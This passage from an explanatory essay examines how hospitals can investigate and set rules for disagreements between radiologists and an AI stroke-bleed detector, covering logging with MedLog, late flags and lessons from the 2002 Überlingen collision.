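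The sample has to include patients who came to no harm and patients who went without the drug because of a false flag. Otherwise, the hospital will learn only about overrides that ended badly. It can't rely on staff to report these cases. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, on signs that routes for reporting AI incidents are "not yet mature enough". HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that people who gave evidence to a UK commission also complained of underreporting. The hospital would find unreported disagreements by searching the software's logs.

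Finding the causes is only useful if the hospital then fixes them. *Hospital managers' experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* cites a study by Kellogg et al., which found that most solutions proposed after such investigations were weak and unlikely to prevent future mistakes. An email reminding radiologists to open flags would probably be too weak. Showing the marked image automatically before a radiologist can sign the report would be more effective. But that might lead inexperienced readers to accept more false flags, so the hospital should test it first.

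### If the flag arrived late

Now suppose the tool raised its flag at minute 12, after the radiologist had signed the report but before the patient received the drug. There was still a bleed on the scan, and the chance that the drug caused the severe bleeding is still 50%. But the radiologist did not override the tool, because it had not raised a flag when they signed the report.

The judgement about the decision changes completely. In the running example, the radiologist reports no bleeding in 8,920 patients, 100 of whom have a bleed. Based on a clean report alone, the chance of a bleed is therefore 1.1%, far below a 10% action threshold. Giving the drug was right on that information, and waiting ten minutes for a second reading would hardly have been worthwhile.

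The most important failure is now in the four minutes between the flag and the drug. If the hospital had made someone responsible for late flags, that person could have phoned the stroke team. If no one had that responsibility, the hospital is more at fault than the radiologist. An automatic check for unopened results would help only if it worked within minutes. If the flag had arrived at minute 20, it would have been too late to prevent the treatment from starting.

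A reviewer who had the report, the flag and the outcome, but not their times, could not tell these cases apart and might blame the radiologist in all of them.

### What to record

| Record | What it helps to establish | How to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| When the flag appeared and when anyone opened it | Whether there was an override | Automatically |
| Software version, alert setting and images analysed | Why the tool raised the flag | Automatically |
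| What the screen showed | How a clinician could have understood the output | Automatically |
| The radiologist's view before seeing the flag | Whether the flag changed anything | One button |
| The reason for an override | Whether the decision was reasonable | A short list or dictation |
| Calls to a second reader | Whether anyone sought help | Phone log |
| When the patient received the drug | Whether the flag could have changed the treatment | Drug chart |

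Hospitals have no widely adopted standard for such records. Noori and colleagues propose one, called MedLog, which creates a record of each use of an AI model. Each record has nine fields, which cover technical details, the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's internal workings, the outputs, the outcomes and user feedback. The feedback field could hold the reason for an override, but no field is specifically for the clinician's view before seeing the output.

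Clinicians will not fill in every record. In a MedLog trial with 15 tetanus patients in Vietnam, they commented on 1,105 of 3,406 records. They ignored alerts more often for the sickest patients, possibly because they already knew how ill those patients were. Unless the doctor notes the reason, the record doesn't show whether they ignored an alert because they considered it redundant or because they were careless.

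Writing things down in an emergency can harm patients by delaying treatment. By the earlier estimate, an average stroke patient loses 1.8 days of healthy life for each minute of delay. At that rate, 1,000 patients who each waited 30 seconds for a form to be filled in would lose about two and a half years of healthy life between them. That is a large loss for records that investigators will seldom need.

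The software can make most of the records in the table, so they take clinicians no time. The radiologist could press "bleed" or "no bleed" before the flag opens, and give a reason, such as "normal vein", only when rejecting the flag. A longer explanation can wait until the patient has had the drug, but the radiologist should give it before learning the outcome, because hindsight will affect what they remember. Pressing the button takes only a second or two, but clinicians who commit to an answer often stick to it.

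Storage also costs money. One MedLog trial, on missed appointments in New York, produced 2.9 million records in eight months. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals could keep detailed records for only a sample of cases or only higher-risk ones. A random sample would probably miss a disagreement that later ends in harm, so a hospital should keep the full record of every disagreement. This would also protect the hospital from the legal effect of missing logs.

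### Deciding in advance whose answer prevails

The radiologist in the stroke case had to decide, with a patient waiting, whether to look at the flag, whom to call and how long the team should wait. The management researcher Shefali Patil calls it unrealistic to expect physicians to interpret AI flawlessly (*Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?*, McCombs School of Business, 2025). A hospital can make these decisions easier by setting a rule beforehand, as aviation did after a collision in 2002.

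On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, reconstructed what happened in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The jets were flying at the same height, and forty-three seconds before the collision a controller in Zurich ordered the passenger jet to descend. Seven seconds later, the automatic collision-warning systems on the two aircraft instructed the passenger jet to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The cargo crew followed the system. The passenger crew had already begun to descend and continued, although the copilot questioned this twice.

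The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the danger too late, and the passenger crew flew against the system's instruction. The investigators also examined the underlying conditions. For years, managers had tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning without the controller's knowledge and cut the main phone lines, so a colleague in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through. *Final Report*, a separate study of the accident, adds that Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two similar near misses.

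The instructions for pilots also contradicted each other. According to ICAO's *ACAS provisions and operational procedures* (2002), a letter from the UN's aviation agency, training guidance from 1997 already told pilots to follow the system if a controller disagreed. But the wording of the passenger jet's operations manual gave controllers the highest priority. A hospital could make the same mistake by putting a sensible rule in a policy document and a different one in the instructions staff use at night.

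ICAO clarified its rules in 2003. The current British text, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the system's instruction even if a controller orders otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the instruction, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. The system also gives a milder warning of nearby traffic, and *ACAS Bulletin 22* explains that pilots must still obey the controller when they get only this warning. A hospital could likewise give staff different instructions for different alerts, such as "look again" for a low score and "call a second reader before treating" for a high one.

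The aviation rule does not justify letting AI prevail in hospitals. FlightGlobal explains that pilots should trust the warning system first because its information is faster and more accurate than the controller's radar. A bleed detector works from the same image as the radiologist and usually has less information about the patient. In the running example, nine in ten of its disputed flags are wrong.

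The systems on the two aircraft also coordinate their instructions, so a crew that disobeys may steer into the other aircraft's path, as happened at Überlingen. When a radiologist rejects a flag, no other system's instructions depend on the radiologist accepting it.

Pilots also have much less time. The instruction comes only 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other, so they can't ask for another opinion, whereas a stroke team can often wait ten minutes for one. And an unnecessary climb usually does little harm, while withholding the drug unnecessarily can leave a patient disabled. Always siding with the radiologist isn't safe either, because some disputed flags are right.

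Hospitals can still write a rule as clear as the aviation one. For a disputed bleed flag, the rule could require the radiologist to open the marked image and, if they still see no bleed, to call a named second reader whose answer is final. The stroke team would hear about the disagreement at once and wait no more than ten minutes. Clinicians could depart from the rule if following it would endanger the patient, and would record why.

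The rule also has to cover cases where the second reader does not answer. If the harm of treating a bleed is nine times the drug's benefit, as in the earlier example, either giving or withholding the drug is a reasonable default early in the treatment window, but withholding it is better near the end. A hospital that disagrees with that ratio can choose a different default, as long as it does so before the patient arrives.
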